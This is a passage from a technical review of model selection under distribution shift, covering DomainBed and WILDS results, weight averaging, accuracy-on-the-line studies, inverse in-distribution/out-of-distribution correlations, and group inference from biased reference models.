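| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| ERM average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Best other average | 67.2 (CORAL) | 64.7 (MMD) | 69.4 (MMD) |

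No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any selection rule. Training-domain validation gave ERM a better average than leave-one-domain-out validation, but Coloured MNIST accounts for most of that difference. Over the other six datasets, ERM averages 69.5% with training-domain validation, 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out and 70.7% with the oracle.

On those six datasets, the best robust method, CORAL, leads ERM by only 0.3 points even with oracle selection, so poor selection can't be the main reason the robust methods failed to beat ERM. Either the searches produced few candidates that were much better than ERM, or the better ones were earlier checkpoints that the oracle rule excluded.

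### Why the rule matters most on Coloured MNIST

DomainBed's Coloured MNIST, which differs from the dataset of the same name that Ahmed and colleagues built, has two classes, and a digit's shape indicates the correct label only 75% of the time. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and only 10% in the third, where the link is reversed. A model that uses only shape can therefore reach 75% accuracy in every domain, while one that uses only colour scores 90%, 80% and 10%.

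| Selection rule | ERM, reversed domain | IRM, reversed domain | ERM, all three | IRM, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 10.0% | 10.1% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 10.0% | 10.0% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 30.0% | 65.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

When the reversed domain is the target, a colour-only model scores about 85% on the pooled source validation data, ten points more than a shape-only model. Selection by training-domain validation therefore favours the colour-only model, whichever training method produced the shape-only one. The oracle result shows that the IRM search included a far more robust candidate, as did the PGI search of Chen and colleagues on PC-MNIST. Leave-one-domain-out validation also favours the colour-only model, because colour and label are linked in the same direction in both source domains.

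ERM fails like this on other kinds of data too. In *WOODS*, Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) built one-dimensional signals and short videos with a similar reversal. Their ERM models scored between 9.8% and 10.2% on the reversed test data.

Leave-one-domain-out validation also does badly when the reversed domain is one of the sources. Suppose the target is the domain with 90% agreement. In the two sources together, colour agrees with the label only about 45% of the time, so ERM learns shape and scores 72.7% on the target with training-domain validation. But leave-one-domain-out validation trains on one source at a time. A model trained on the 80% domain learns colour and scores about 10% on the reversed domain. A model trained on the reversed domain learns the opposite colour rule and scores about 20% on the 80% domain. A hyperparameter setting that prevents the network from learning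 anything would score 50%, the level of random guessing, and would be selected. This probably explains why, with leave-one-domain-out validation, several methods scored within a point of 50% on this target and ERM scored 46.0%.

### WILDS and validation on other domains

The evidence from natural shifts is more favorable to validation on unseen domains. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications, such as a move to new hospitals or countries. They normally choose hyperparameters and stopping points on validation data with a shift similar to the one in the test data. In the wildlife dataset, for example, the training photographs come from 243 cameras, the validation photographs from another 32 and the test photographs from a further 48.

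Most of the datasets also have an in-distribution validation set. In the wildlife dataset, it contains photographs from the training cameras, taken on different days from the training photographs. In Appendix D.1, Koh and colleagues tune ERM using each kind of validation set and compare the results on the six datasets where this is possible. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Dataset | Domains | Measure | Test score, tuned in-distribution | Test score, tuned on other domains |
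|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife) | 323 cameras | Macro F1 | 29.8 ± 0.6 | 31.0 ± 1.3 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | 5 hospitals | Accuracy, % | 65.8 ± 4.9 | 70.3 ± 6.4 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 16 years × 5 regions | Worst-region accuracy, % | 31.9 ± 0.8 | 32.8 ± 0.5 |
| PovertyMap (asset wealth) | 23 countries, urban and rural | Worst-case correlation | 0.46 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.07 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 2,586 reviewers | 10th-percentile accuracy, % | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.8 ± 0.8 |
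| Py150 (code completion) | 8,421 repositories | Accuracy on method and class names, % | 67.9 ± 0.1 | 67.9 ± 0.1 |

(Macro F1 averages a measure of accuracy over all species, so rare animals count as much as common ones.)

Tuning on other domains gave a better test score on three datasets and the same score on the other three. The three gains are uncertain because each is less than two standard errors, assuming the runs are independent. Koh and colleagues averaged ten runs on Camelyon17 and usually three on the other datasets. There is good evidence that tuning on other domains did not lower test scores on these shifts, but weaker evidence that it raised them. On Camelyon17, it lowered in-distribution accuracy from 98.7% to 93.2%.

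Koh and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differs from DomainBed's. WILDS datasets tend to have many more domains, and DomainBed's few domains can be very different from each other, such as cartoons and photographs. WILDS also keeps the validation domains out of training, whichever validation set is used to select the model. DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out method instead scores models trained on fewer domains, then uses the best-scoring hyperparameters to train a new model on all the training domains.

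The number of domains doesn't explain the results well. Camelyon17 has the fewest domains of the six datasets but the largest gain, while Amazon and Py150 have thousands and show no gain. Similarity between domains may matter more. On DomainBed's natural-image datasets, leave-one-domain-out validation reduced ERM's accuracy most on PACS (2.4 points), which mixes photographs with cartoons and sketches. However, Office-Home and DomainNet also mix styles, and ERM lost less than half a point on each. The two benchmarks disagree only slightly if Coloured MNIST is excluded.

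Shifted validation data helped robust methods overtake ERM in the experiments of Ahmed and colleagues, but not in WILDS. Koh and colleagues compared ERM with CORAL, IRM and group DRO, and ERM did best on eight of the ten datasets. CORAL beat ERM on iWildCam, 32.8 to 31.0. All three methods beat ERM on CivilComments, a set of online comments with demographic groups, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. The groups in CivilComments are present and labelled in both the training and validation data, so selection there was easier.

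The comparison favors ERM, because Koh and colleagues generally tuned hyperparameters such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for the other methods. They tried only three penalty weights for CORAL and four for IRM, and did not tune any of group DRO's own settings.

### Unstable target accuracy within a training run

After fixing the hyperparameters, developers still have to pick a checkpoint. In *Ensemble of Averages* (2022), Arpit, Wang and colleagues tracked source and target accuracy through 5,000 training steps on Terra Incognita. The source accuracy of their ERM models levelled off, but target accuracy kept swinging widely from one measurement to the next. Two checkpoints with almost the same validation score could therefore differ greatly in target accuracy.

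The validation score's ranking of the checkpoints was evaluated by its Spearman correlation with target accuracy. The correlation is 1 when both measures rank the checkpoints in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The measurement was then repeated with averaged weights.

| Target camera | Single model | Single model, averaged weights | Ensemble | Ensemble, averaged weights |
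|---|---|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| L43 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

The averaging procedure is simple. Let $\theta_i$ be the network's weights after step $i$, and let $t_0$ be a step soon after training begins. From then on, the developer keeps a second set of weights,

$$\hat\theta_t = \frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\sum_{i=t_0}^{t}\theta_i .$$

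The average $\hat\theta_t$ does not affect training, which continues from the ordinary weights $\theta_t$. The developer uses the average only to compute validation scores and, at the end, to make predictions. If a weight alternates between 0.2 and 0.6, its running average goes 0.2, 0.4, 0.33, 0.4 and settles close to 0.4. After a thousand steps, each new set of weights makes up about 0.1% of the average, so neighbouring averaged checkpoints are nearly identical.

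Averaging weights also acts like an ensemble, a set of models whose outputs are combined. To show this, Arpit and colleagues expand each checkpoint's output around the averaged weights. In the mean over checkpoints, the first-order terms cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero, and the second-order terms were mostly close to zero in their measurements. The averaged network's output is therefore close to the checkpoints' mean output.

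Arpit and colleagues sampled checkpoints throughout training, so the correlations could be high just because both accuracies rise smoothly, even if validation accuracy can't separate two late checkpoints. With averaging, late checkpoints differ so little that choosing between them matters less. The ensembles in the table combine six models, and averaging their weights made the ranking worse for camera L43. Each of these figures comes from a single ensemble, so the drop could be due to chance.

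Weight averaging raised mean target accuracy from 64.0% to 66.5% on the five larger DomainBed datasets (all but the two versions of MNIST), using an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and training-domain validation. An ensemble of ordinary models reached 66.8%, and an ensemble of weight-averaged models reached 68.0%. All of these use the ERM loss, so a developer could have obtained these gains without target data.

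Better checkpoint selection accounts for only part of the improvement, because averaging also makes the models themselves better. When Arpit and colleagues mixed all the domains and tested in distribution, averaging raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.8% on PACS and from 77.1% to 83.6% on Office-Home. Their experiments don't show how much each effect contributed to the gain on unseen domains.

A good ranking within one run doesn't help to choose between runs either. Arpit and colleagues found a poor rank correlation between source and target accuracy across independently trained models. An ensemble avoids the choice by using all the models. Unlike averaging, which changes the models being ranked, the calibration-based rule of Liu and colleagues changes the score used to rank them.

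Cha and colleagues introduced weight averaging for domain generalisation in 2021 with a method called SWAD. According to Arpit and colleagues, SWAD averages the weights over one continuous stretch of training and uses the source validation loss to choose where it starts and ends. SWAD scored 66.9% on the same five datasets, slightly more than simple averaging, but it adds three hyperparameters and requires validation two to six times as often.

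### Test information in the benchmarks

DomainBed's comparisons assume that the developer has no information about the target domain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) that such information leaks in through pretraining and oracle selection.

Most DomainBed models start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the target domain also consists of photographs, the model has effectively already trained on similar labelled images. Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing fine-tuning, which trains the whole network on the source domains, with linear probing, which trains only the last layer and leaves the ImageNet features unchanged. If target accuracy mainly reflected learning from the source domains, fine-tuning should have clearly higher target accuracy than linear probing.

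| Target | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, average | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| Office-Home, average, self-supervised pretraining | 43.4% | 57.3% |

Linear probing matched or beat fine-tuning on targets that resemble ImageNet, but did far worse on sketches. Its advantage on Office-Home also disappeared with MoCo-v2, a self-supervised pretraining method that uses no labels. This is good evidence that some DomainBed scores largely measure how well a method preserves its pretrained features. Whether this counts as a leak depends on the purpose. Yu and colleagues accept that developers who only want high target accuracy should use the strongest pretrained weights they can get, but it is a problem when researchers credit that accuracy to what a method learned from the source domains.

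Yu and colleagues measured how much target accuracy rises with oracle selection, which chooses hyperparameters on the target instead of on source validation data. They split DomainNet and NICO++, a photo collection with domains such as grass, water and dim light, into groups of three domains, then trained on one group and tested on the other. The gain ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points. That is enough to change the ranking of methods, since no method in DomainBed beat ERM's average by a full point.

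Following DomainBed's training-domain rule doesn't fully prevent target-domain information from leaking into model selection, because researchers can use target results beforehand to narrow the hyperparameter range they search. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each trained model on several target domains, so that one setting has to suit all of them. In their experiments, choosing a single setting for three targets reduced the gain from oracle selection by 35% to 79%.

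They reran ERM and nine other methods with self-supervised pretraining and selected models on source validation data. Where a dataset had enough domains, they used two as targets at a time. The table shows average accuracy over five datasets.

| Starting weights | ERM | ERM's rank of ten | SWAD | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50, old protocol | 69.6% | 6 | 72.9% | 70.9% (CORAL) |
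| Self-supervised ResNet-50 | 65.7% | 6 | 69.0% | 67.9% (RSC) |
| Self-supervised vision transformer | 71.8% | 5 | 73.8% | 72.0% (RSC) |

SWAD came first each time, beating ERM by two to three points. The other rankings changed a good deal. RSC, which suppresses the features that a network relies on most, was below ERM under the old protocol and came second under the new one. Fishr and SagNet, which look for features shared by all domains, beat ERM by 0.6 points under the old protocol but fell slightly behind it with the self-supervised ResNet-50. On the vision transformer, no method other than SWAD led ERM by more than 0.2 points. The most reliable improvement thus came from SWAD, which keeps the ERM loss and changes only which weights the developer uses.

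### Where ERM stands now

In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) tune parts of ERM training that DomainBed left fixed. They train until source validation accuracy stops improving, cut the learning rate to a tenth, and stop the third time progress stalls. Then they retrain for the same length of time on the training and validation data together. They also average the weights, start from stronger pretrained weights, and train a new last layer for several hundred steps before adjusting the rest of the network.

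With ResNet-50, ERM++ averaged 68.9% on the five larger DomainBed datasets, compared with 64.2% for plain ERM and 66.9% for SWAD. Adding MIRO, which keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones, raised ERM++'s average to 69.4%. This 0.5-point gain is much smaller than the 1.7 points MIRO added to plain ERM.

Retraining on the validation data added 1.2 points to the average, almost entirely because accuracy on DomainNet rose from 45.8% to 50.8%. Holding data back for validation can therefore lower accuracy noticeably. But after retraining on that data, the developer has no validation score for the final model and has to trust that the training length chosen for the earlier model also suits this one.

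Part of ERM++'s gain over ERM comes from better pretraining, and Yu and colleagues' results suggest that this part could be large on targets similar to the pretraining data. ERM++ still sets a higher standard for robust methods, because a method that beats DomainBed's 2020 version of ERM by two points may do no better than ERM with careful tuning and weight averaging.

In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025, revised 2026), Zhu, Deng and colleagues offer an explanation for ERM's strength. In most standard benchmarks, one classifier can be right in every domain, since a dog is labelled a dog in both photographs and cartoons. The best possible classifier then doesn't need information about which domain an image comes from. Methods that use domain information therefore lose one possible advantage over ERM, although ERM isn't guaranteed to find this classifier from a few source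 domains.

Their term posterior drift refers to the opposite case, in which the best prediction for the same input changes between domains. Let $f_{\text{pool}}$ be the best classifier that sees only the input $X$, and $f_{\text{DI}}$ the best that also sees some information $M$ about the domain. Let $\gamma$ be the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely labels given $X$ and $M$. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error rates satisfy

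$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_{\text{DI}}\}\big] \;\le\; R_{\text{pool}} - R_{\text{DI}} \;\le\; \Pr\big(f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_{\text{DI}}\big).$$

Suppose two equally common groups of readers judge the same comment, and 90% of the first group but only 20% of the second find it offensive. The pooled probability is 55%, so the pooled classifier predicts "offensive" and is wrong 45% of the time. A classifier that knows the group is wrong 15% of the time. Their predictions differ only for the second group, which makes up half the readers and has $\gamma = 0.6$, so the lower bound is half of 0.6, or 30 points, which equals the difference in error. No choice of checkpoint or hyperparameter can close this gap for a model that sees only the comment.

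Coloured MNIST also has posterior drift, because the most likely label for a given coloured digit differs between domains. Zhu and colleagues address this kind of drift by giving the model information about the domain, such as a description of the readers or a sample of unlabelled target data. A developer restricted to source-only selection could use the description if it were available before deployment, but not the sample.

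## When in-distribution accuracy ranks models correctly under shift

DomainBed and WILDS evaluate a selection rule by the few models it picks. A more direct check is to train many models on the same data, measure each one's accuracy in distribution and under shift, and compare the two rankings. On some shifts the rankings are almost identical, and on others they are partly reversed.

### The linear trend

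Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 trained models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to vision transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy under shift against its in-distribution accuracy, after applying the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$ to both. This is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1, 97.7% into 2 and 99.9% into 3, so it spreads out the scores near 100%. On many shifts the models then lay close to a straight line:

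$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy under shift}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy}) + b .$$

Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. It can hold even when every model loses a lot of accuracy under shift, as long as the loss is predictable from the in-distribution score.

The table shows most of the shifts where Miller and colleagues found a linear trend. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transformed accuracy under shift that the line accounts for. The last column uses $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, with $r=\sqrt{R^2}$, to roughly estimate how often in-distribution accuracy ranks two randomly chosen models correctly. The formula is exact if the transformed accuracies follow a bivariate normal distribution.

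| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 | 92% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the test set | 219 | 0.996 | 98% |
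| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 | 95% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 | 96% |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 | 89% |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 | 76% |

Miller and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10.2, changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, but not away from it ($R^2 = 0.99$ in each case). They found the same on four other shifts, including FMoW.

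The clearest exception was Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with images from five hospitals. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Strong data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, reduced but did not eliminate it.

Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the trend, to an $R^2$ of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that its pixel values varied together as they do in photographs, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. In-distribution accuracy can therefore rank models much better under one shift than under a seemingly similar one, and a developer with only source data can't tell which kind to expect.

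### Candidates on the line and off it

If $a$ is positive and all candidates lie exactly on the line, the candidate with the highest in-distribution accuracy is also the most accurate under shift. The developer doesn't need to know $a$ or $b$, because they are the same for every candidate. On the probit scale, this is a case of Liu and colleagues' condition, in which the target score is an increasing function of the source score plus a remainder, here the model's vertical distance from the line.

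Small deviations from the line matter when candidates are close together. The models in these experiments include very weak ones, which are easy to rank below strong ones. Suppose $R^2$ is 0.99 across all the models, but a developer's candidates have in-distribution scores only a tenth as spread out. If the deviations stay the same size, $R^2$ among the candidates falls to about 0.5, and the estimated share of pairs ranked correctly falls from 97% to 75%. The developer can therefore use a nearly perfect linear fit to tell strong models from weak ones, but may not be able to use it to choose among the ten best checkpoints.

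A robust training method is useful to the extent that it produces models above the line. Researchers call a model's height above the trend for ordinarily trained models its effective robustness. A model on the line gains accuracy under shift only by gaining accuracy in distribution, which developers already pursue with ERM. In-distribution selection can reject a model above the line because its in-distribution accuracy is very slightly lower than another model's, as it would the PGI model tuned on unseen colours in the coloured-digit experiments.

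A line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under shift, fitted to ordinarily trained models, supports using in-distribution accuracy to choose among similar models. It is weak evidence for using in-distribution accuracy to compare those models with robust ones. Pretraining can also change the line. On iWildCam, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10.2, fine-tuned ImageNet models stayed on the usual line, but ImageNet models used without any CIFAR-10 training followed another, with closer to equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. Miller and colleagues leave open whether raising in-distribution accuracy is the best or only way to improve accuracy under shift.

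### Why a spurious correlation breaks the line

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple model with two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The inputs for class $y$ have a normal distribution around $y\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$ and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, so its in-distribution accuracy is $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$. Substituting the shifted values gives

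$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert} .$$

The first term on the right is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, and the second is the remainder. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so $\theta\cdot\Delta/\lVert\theta\rVert$ is usually about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. With $d = 10{,}000$, that is about 0.01, so all classifiers lie near the line.

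The derivation requires $\Delta$ to be independent of $\theta$. This assumption fails under a systematic shift, because training gives weight to the background, which the shift changes. In an invented two-dimensional example, the object feature has mean $y$ and the background feature has mean $2y$, both with standard deviation 1. The shift reverses the sign of the background's mean.

| Weight on object : background | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
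|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 2 : 1 | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| 1 : 2 | 98.7% | 9.0% |

In-distribution accuracy ranks these three classifiers in exactly the wrong order. The last is the best possible classifier in distribution, so more training data of the same kind would lead ERM towards it.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for linear regression. If the noise in the spurious features changes enough between the two distributions, adding another spurious feature to the model lowers its in-distribution loss but raises its loss under shift.

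Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. They add that spurious features can have this effect by overshadowing the more complex features that matter, which leaves a large space of nuisance features. Label noise may therefore have contributed to the failures of in-distribution selection on PC-MNIST and DomainBed's Coloured MNIST.

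### Inverse correlations in real datasets

Teney and colleagues looked for reversals on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each. They used ten new seeds and ten training lengths, from one to ten epochs, for each network, which gave 1,000 ERM models. They then repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 last layers at once and adds a penalty when the layers respond to the same features. This produced another 24,000 models with a much wider range of accuracies.

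For nearly all of the ten networks, the ERM models that were more accurate in distribution tended to be less accurate at the new hospital. The differences in in-distribution accuracy were small, and some of the trends were visible only in enlarged plots. Among the more varied models the decline was obvious, and it often began after both accuracies had risen together. In those cases, a developer who kept increasing in-distribution accuracy would first raise accuracy at the new hospital and then lower it.

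Part of this evidence comes from models that few developers would train, but Teney and colleagues' other experiments are closer to ordinary practice. They trained standard networks on five more datasets with ERM and common variants, such as class balancing and training on blended examples, and recorded accuracy in distribution and under shift after every epoch. The two accuracies were inversely correlated to some extent on four of the five datasets. On Waterbirds and on a dataset of arXiv papers whose distribution changes over time, they peaked at different epochs. The choice of training method also involved a trade-off between the two accuracies, so in-distribution validation was a poor guide to both when to stop training and which method to use.

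These results conflict with a large study by Wenzel and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned many pretrained models on many datasets. As Teney and colleagues describe it, that study showed linear trends on some datasets and no clear trend on others, but no inverse correlations. Wenzel and colleagues advised developers who want robustness to focus on lowering in-distribution error.

Teney and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of models. When they kept only their Camelyon17 ERM models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the decline disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar in-distribution accuracy and very different accuracy at the new hospital, as Wenzel and colleagues had found. The networks' accuracy at the new hospital varies so much that pooling them hides the trend within each one. Keeping only the last epoch also discards the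 checkpoints where the trade-off shows.

Selecting models by in-distribution accuracy can hide evidence that this method fails. Teney and colleagues criticise a comparison of network architectures that kept only the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy and then measured their robustness. Researchers who do this can't find a model that is more robust but less accurate in-distribution, because they have already discarded it. Developers who save only the checkpoint with the best validation score have the same problem.

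The inverse correlations do not show that improving robustness always lowers in-distribution accuracy. Other researchers have used additional knowledge about the task to beat both the best in-distribution accuracy and the best shifted accuracy that Teney and colleagues reached on Camelyon17. Teney and colleagues also say that it is hard to estimate how common inverse correlations are. They advise tracking several measures, such as accuracy on more than one distribution, which developers can do only if they have some shifted data.

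### Whether benchmarks with a line test for spurious correlations

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no robust method clearly beat ERM in DomainBed. This could mean that spurious correlations seldom do much harm in practice, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most leading benchmarks don't test for them. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features. They show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold, yet it was still present in most of the datasets they examined.

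According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by three of the same researchers, a benchmark is a suitable test only if the non-causal link with the label reverses in the target domain or its signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise. The table of invented classifiers above shows a reversal.

On this view, ERM's success on benchmarks where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy fall on a line is unsurprising, and is little evidence of how it handles systematic shift. But benchmarks built from real shifts may represent deployment better than artificial reversals do. If a feature keeps predicting the label across hospitals or countries, a developer may have no reason to avoid it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures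 from Spurious Correlations* that such a feature can help on average while harming many individual predictions.

To find such cases, they developed OODSelect, which uses a table of which models classify which target examples correctly. It searches for a subset of those examples, of a given size, on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy across models. They then measure the final correlation on separate models that were not used to choose the examples. The next table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, with percentages calculated from the subset sizes.

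| Dataset | Models | Target examples | Largest subset | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

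In the chest X-ray experiment, models learned from four X-ray collections to tell whether an image shows any medical finding, and were tested on a fifth. The correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the fifth collection was 0.86 over the whole collection, but −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. The other 23% of the images must therefore account for the positive trend.

The cut-off of −0.3 is lenient. By the same conversion as before, in-distribution accuracy would still order about 40% of pairs correctly at −0.3 and about 30% at −0.60, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Salaudeen and colleagues also count any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, whereas most of the shifts in Miller and colleagues' table have correlations above 0.98. Salaudeen and colleagues' finding of accuracy on the line for Camelyon17 is therefore compatible with the wide scatter that Miller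 and colleagues found there.

The search deliberately looks for examples on which better models do worse, so its results need to be compared with controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so hard or mislabelled examples alone don't explain the negative correlations. The negative correlations became weaker but did not disappear when the search and the measurement used different families of networks. Selecting the target images least similar to the source images, as measured by a pretrained vision-language model, did not find the negative correlations, so a developer probably couldn't assemble such a subset just by collecting unusual-looking images.

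There is less evidence that spurious features cause the negative correlations. In the chest X-rays, the label "Pleural Other" applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the whole target, a difference too small to explain most of the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues also used language and vision models to describe the selected images in other datasets, but the results were inconsistent. They note that people may not be able to see or name the features involved.

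The published abstract says only that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of aggregation, while another version says it often is. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, since the subset in PACS is so small. Still, the X-ray result shows that in-distribution accuracy can rank models badly on most examples in a target collection and well on others. In the group-weight formula, this corresponds to a large change in the test shares $q_g$. If deployment brings more of the examples on which in-distribution accuracy ranks models badly, the model with the best average accuracy on the benchmark may be the wrong choice.

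### Checks that use unlabelled target data

Developers can use unlabelled examples from the target domain to check whether accuracy follows a line. This is no longer source-only selection, but unlabelled examples are often much easier to get than labelled ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), by Baek and colleagues, introduced a check that uses agreement, the share of inputs on which two models predict the same label. The developer measures agreement for many pairs of neural networks, on source and target data, and plots the results on the same probit scale. When accuracy follows a line, agreement usually follows one with nearly the same slope and intercept.

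*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) explains how to turn this into an accuracy estimate. The developer fits the agreement line and applies its slope and intercept to each model's probit-transformed in-distribution accuracy. For example, a model with 95% in-distribution accuracy has a probit score of 1.645. If the slope is 0.8 and the intercept is −0.3, its predicted score on the target is $0.8 \times 1.645 - 0.3 = 1.016$, or about 84.5% accuracy. Because the same rising line applies to every candidate, their ranking doesn't change, so the developer can use this version to help decide whether to trust in-distribution selection but not to correct it.

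*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) analyses when the pattern occurs in a simplified regression model, and reports experiments on corrupted images and Camelyon17 that are consistent with the theory. Agreement could still mislead when all the candidates share a spurious feature. For example, networks that classify by background would all agree that a zebra in a bamboo forest is a bird.

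Other methods predict accuracy from a model's confidence or from how its outputs are spread across classes. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten predictors, including agreement, on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each predictor's scores ranked the models by true target accuracy. Most predictors did well on synthetic corruptions, where earlier work had mostly tested them, but generally failed on natural shifts.

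One of the ten, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold and uses the share of target examples above it as the predicted accuracy. This prediction can be badly wrong when a model is confident because the background is familiar, as the ERM models were in the anomaly test of Ahmed and colleagues. Under systematic shift every background is familiar, so the predicted accuracy could be high even when most predictions are wrong.

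## Inferring validation groups from a biased reference model

With group labels for their validation images, developers can select models by their accuracy on minority groups, but these labels are expensive to collect and can be impossible to get for features such as ethnicity. Tsirigotis and colleagues replace the labels with the predictions of a second classifier trained to rely on easy cues. Ahmed and colleagues had already trained models with groups inferred from an early ERM model, but Tsirigotis and colleagues also use inferred groups to select the model.

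### Splitting the validation set by a biased model's predictions

Tsirigotis and colleagues first pretrain a network on the training images with self-supervision, mostly using a version of MoCo-v2, which trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and different features to copies of different images. They then freeze the network and fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from its features. Such a simple classifier tends to use the easiest cue, so its mistakes, like those of Ahmed and colleagues' early ERM model, suggest which images belong to a minority.

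Let $S_{y,b}$ be the validation images with true label $y$ that the biased model assigns to class $b$. With $K$ classes there are $K^2$ such cells, and the score of a candidate $f$ is its average accuracy over them:

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K}\;\frac{1}{|S_{y,b}|}\sum_{i\in S_{y,b}}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)=y_i\} .$$

A second version takes the lowest cell accuracy instead of the average. Tsirigotis and colleagues found it more suitable for tasks with few classes. With ten classes there are 100 cells, and many may hold only a few images, so the lowest accuracy can be mostly noise.

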